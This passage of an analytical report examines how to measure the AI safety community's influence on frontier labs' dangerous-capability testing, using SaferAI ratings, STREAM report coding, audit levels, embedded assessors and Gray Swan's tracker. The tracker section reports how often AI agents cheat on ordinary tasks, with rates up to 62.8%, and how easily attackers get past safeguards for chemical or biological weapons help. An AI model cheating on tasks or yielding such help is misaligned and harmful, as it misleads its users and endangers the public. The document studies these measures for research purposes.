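| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 13.2 | 3 of 220 (1.4%) |
| The same three and G42 | 13.0 | 2 of 495 (0.4%) |
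| The same three, with G42 left out of the study | 14.3 | 2 of 165 (1.2%) |
| Anthropic alone | 16.3 | 1 of 12 (8.3%) |

Moving G42 hardly changes the gap. In the last row, only Anthropic counts as strongly tied. Anthropic has the highest score of the twelve companies, but this comparison could never reach the usual 5% significance level, because any company has a one in twelve chance (about 8%) of coming first.

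Scores also vary widely within the strongly tied group, which the averages don't show. Anthropic and OpenAI score 18 and 17 points above the average of the other nine companies, while Google DeepMind scores only 4 points above it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore account for almost 90% of the gap, and anything else they have in common could explain it.

Noise in the marks probably explains very little of the gap. If each company's total had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the error in the gap would have a standard deviation of only 2 points (3 × √(1/3 + 1/9)).

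### How much leniency would erase the gap

The largest steps on SaferAI's scale are worth 25 points. If the raters scored a company one such step too high on some share of the criteria, by weight, its total would rise by 25 times that share. To produce the whole 13.2-point gap, they would have to score all three companies one such step too high on about 53% of the criteria. If they also scored the other nine one such step too low, about 26% of the criteria for each group would be enough.

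The real figure would be higher because the steps at the bottom of the scale are smaller and many of the marks are low. With steps of 15 points, SaferAI would have to be lenient on 88% of the criteria. With steps of 10 points, even leniency on every criterion wouldn't be enough. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for each mark, so somebody would probably have noticed such widespread leniency.

A much smaller bias would still make the result non-significant. If the raters scored the three companies 6 points too high, the true gap would be 7.2 points, and 13 of the 220 groupings (5.9%) would have a gap at least that large. Scoring the three companies one 25-point step too high on 24% of the criteria would produce this bias.

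Documentation is even harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap, since perfectly fair raters would also reward longer and firmer policies. Reporting only the 1.4% addresses chance, which is the smallest problem here. Even if the whole gap came from testing, the community might not be the cause, because the three companies also differ from most of the others in their models' capability, their size and the countries whose laws they follow.

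### Changes that would separate the parts

Researchers could get more out of the existing ratings with a few changes, each of which helps with a different part of the gap.

| Change | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring with company names removed | Leniency towards particular companies | Criteria that suit some companies better |
| Two independent coders | Noise | Opinions that both coders share |
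| Choosing criteria before grouping the companies | The researcher's freedom to pick a result | Any bias in the scores |
| Analysing the items on testing separately | Points for unrelated subjects, such as board structure | Differences in disclosure |
| Adding items the community did not promote | Differences in disclosure and general leniency | Other causes that affect only testing |

To hide which company wrote each document, an editor would have to replace both the name "Anthropic" and terms such as "Long-Term Benefit Trust" and "Responsible Scaling Policy", which anyone who follows the field would recognise. The raters should also guess at the end which company wrote each document. If most guess correctly, the blinding has failed. Another option is to show different raters the same passage with randomly assigned company names. Apart from noise, any difference in their marks would then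 come from the name.

The rescoring would have to be fairly large. Suppose that the blind and original marks typically differ by about 20 points, and that these differences are independent. Rescoring 20 criteria for all twelve companies (240 marks) would estimate the leniency towards the three companies to within about 6 points, but a bias of 6 points is enough to make the gap insignificant. Rescoring all 780 marks would narrow the margin to about 3 points.

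Using two coders is routine in other research on AI evaluations. In *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers separately classified 730 recommendations about how to evaluate AI systems. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.865 and 0.895 on the questions that allowed only one answer, compared with about 0.51 in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. Sorting recommendations into types is easier than deciding whether a company has kept a vague promise, so coders of safety frameworks should expect agreement closer to 0.51. At least one coder should come from outside the safety community, or the two may agree because they have the same sympathies.

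If the groups didn't really differ on any of SaferAI's 65 criteria, about three would still show a difference at the 5% level by chance. The researcher should therefore write down the definition of a tie, the criteria and the weights before looking at any scores. It's too late to do this convincingly for the 2025 assessment, which is already public, but a researcher could do it for the next edition of a rating.

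Researchers can already analyse testing separately. In AI Lab Watch's risk assessment category, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 35%, and the other four companies in its 2025 table average less than 1%. In the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the same three each have a C+ for Risk Assessment, and the best of the other six has a D+. The gap therefore remains when a researcher excludes governance and lobbying. But both scores depend on what companies disclose, and raters from the community produced or organised both.

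Comparison items would help with that. The safety community has mostly campaigned about catastrophic risks, so its influence should have little effect on whether a company watermarks its images or protects its users' data. A talent for writing policies, or a rater's general goodwill, should affect those items about as much as the items on testing. If companies with strong ties to the community lead by 20 points on testing and 15 on privacy, the community's influence could explain only 5 points of the testing lead, compared with 18 if the privacy lead were 2 points.

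Scores on the comparison items have to vary between companies. Fourteen of the 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study got full marks on watermarking, so it would be almost useless as a comparison. Privacy scores vary more, but companies that sell to businesses may do well on privacy because their customers insist on it, whatever the companies think about catastrophic risk. If those companies have weak ties to the community, the comparison would make the community's influence look too large. Using several unrelated items would make the result depend less on the problems with any one of them.

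### Coding test reports with STREAM

Reports on particular models describe testing more directly than frameworks do, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard for judging these reports. It has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A good report includes, for example, what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out, which version of the model the company tested, how it elicited the model's abilities and how human experts did on the same questions. Coders mark each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

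*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two analysts worked independently and then settled their disagreements with a third analyst's help. They also invited each company's safety team to object.

OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions about biological risks. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. The standard can therefore show differences among the three companies that share a C+ in the 2026 Index, although the reports are a year older than the Index. All three reports missed the same seven criteria. None gave example questions, a full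 account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

These omissions can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on a test about solving problems in virology laboratories, which suggests no progress, but it used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that developed the test, later used a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When the analysts added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and roughly the same on the others. The comparison is inexact because the experts took the harder version of the virology test.

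McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, "not the quality of the underlying evaluations". A company could get full marks for an honest and complete report on a poor test. The first version of STREAM also leaves out human uplift trials and red-teaming, which some developers rely on heavily.

For an influence study, the sample is the bigger limitation. The analysts chose companies whose reports had enough detail, and said that some others had published no report on their flagship models or too little to assess. All three chosen companies belong to the strongly tied group in the example above, so their results can't be used to compare the groups. Meta and xAI have since published more, and a researcher could code their newer reports. Companies with no report should have their own category, because scoring them zero would count a missing report as evidence of bad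 testing.

Reuel and colleagues show that much wider coverage is possible, at least for general benchmarks. Their tool combines public results for 5,816 models. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported results, the outside groups filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to reproduce them, and the developers filled in 0.0%. Most of these benchmarks are unrelated to dangerous capabilities, but coders could use the same method to look beyond the best-documented companies.

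### What auditors could find out

Researchers can't find out what public reports leave out by coding them, however carefully, so somebody has to look inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor sees and how confident the auditor can be.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor can detect | What it can miss |
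|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks, with queries to several versions of the model and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and other documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months, with some access to the model's internals, decision records and staff | Careless testing, selective reporting of results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas it examines | Problems in areas it doesn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
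| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, and large training runs that the company hasn't disclosed | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with checks on computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

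Level 2 is the lowest level that would be enough for an influence study. An auditor at that level repeats a sample of the company's tests to check that they happened as described, and looks at records to see whether the company followed its release procedure. The level itself shouldn't be the outcome measure, though, because it describes how much the auditor could see, and a company that gives auditors more access may still have careless testers.

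Cost is one obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. At that price, level 2 audits of all twelve companies with frameworks would cost at least $12 million. When the group published the proposal in January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. The two higher levels were not yet feasible.

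Most outside testing has been much shallower. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get days rather than weeks to test a model. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper distinguishes between evaluators' access to the model, the information they receive and the time they have. Researchers could record all three for each new model, where the company or the evaluator discloses them.

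If a study already counts community nonprofits' access to test a company's models as a tie, its outcome measure for testing access should include only the access that governments and commercial testers get.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have recently gone further. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. According to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

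METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. Syzov reports that these categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

OpenAI followed in November 2026, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

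METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) shows why this kind of access is valuable. Anthropic had given METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and a lot of other internal data. METR agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A study could count such disagreements, or record whether the assessor confirmed that the company applied its own thresholds.

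Redactions limit how far outsiders can check the assessor's work. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories it had announced in October. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

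Different redaction and delay terms could also create false differences between companies. If one developer delays a critical finding and another doesn't, the first will look better in any study that collects reports on a fixed date. A researcher should record these terms for each assessment and compare only findings that no company could have kept out of its report.

### Gray Swan's tests of released models

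Outsiders can also test a model once it is on the market, without relying on the developer's account of it. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, with 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models. Some benchmarks measure how easily an attacker can get past a model's safeguards to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Another measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

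OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's report on the launch (2026) gives 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and puts open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. This appears to be the comparison an influence study needs, because both groups take the same tests and companies gain no advantage from writing well.

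But the tracker measures how models behave, not how developers test them. A model might rarely cheat because of its training, even if its developer ran few dangerous capability evaluations. Another developer might find through careful tests that its model cheats and release it anyway. The tracker's results could support a separate study of whether companies close to the community release better-behaved models.

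Researchers running that study would also have to choose in advance which model represents each company. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate of any model. Researchers could therefore rank Google DeepMind well ahead of Grok 4.7's developer or behind it, depending on which model they chose.

### Who gets assessed, and by whom

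The measures closest to testing cover the fewest companies with weak ties to the community, and people from the community do much of the work.

| Measure | Developers with weak ties | Background of the assessors |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM coding of 2025 reports | None | The standard's authors come from METR, SecureBio, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Stanford, and one is independent |
| Audit levels | None yet, as this is a proposal | The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, along with university researchers and others |
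| Embedded assessors | None, as the agreements are with Anthropic and OpenAI | METR and Apollo Research come from the community, while Accenture, which also evaluates Anthropic's models, is a consulting firm |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Several, including Nvidia and Z.ai | A commercial start-up |

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks and now assesses two developers from the inside, which makes its position especially awkward for an influence study. If its presence makes Anthropic test more carefully, that is influence by the community, and METR is also the organisation reporting it.

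Critics have raised the general problem publicly. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with the safety community. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, includes an employment check that misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard can't stop a company from using future access as leverage.

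Disclosure makes some of these conflicts easier to weigh. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Transluce had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. It now assesses OpenAI, whose employees gave it less than those of its competitor Anthropic. It isn't obvious which way these donations would push its findings, and researchers shouldn't assume a direction.

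Companies outside the strongly tied group may soon have assessors too. Anthropic says that it and other companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If developers with weak ties keep that pledge, researchers could compare what assessors find in both groups. Some assessors would need to come from outside the community, and at least a few should work in both groups. Otherwise, differences in the findings could reflect who the assessors were rather than how the companies differ.
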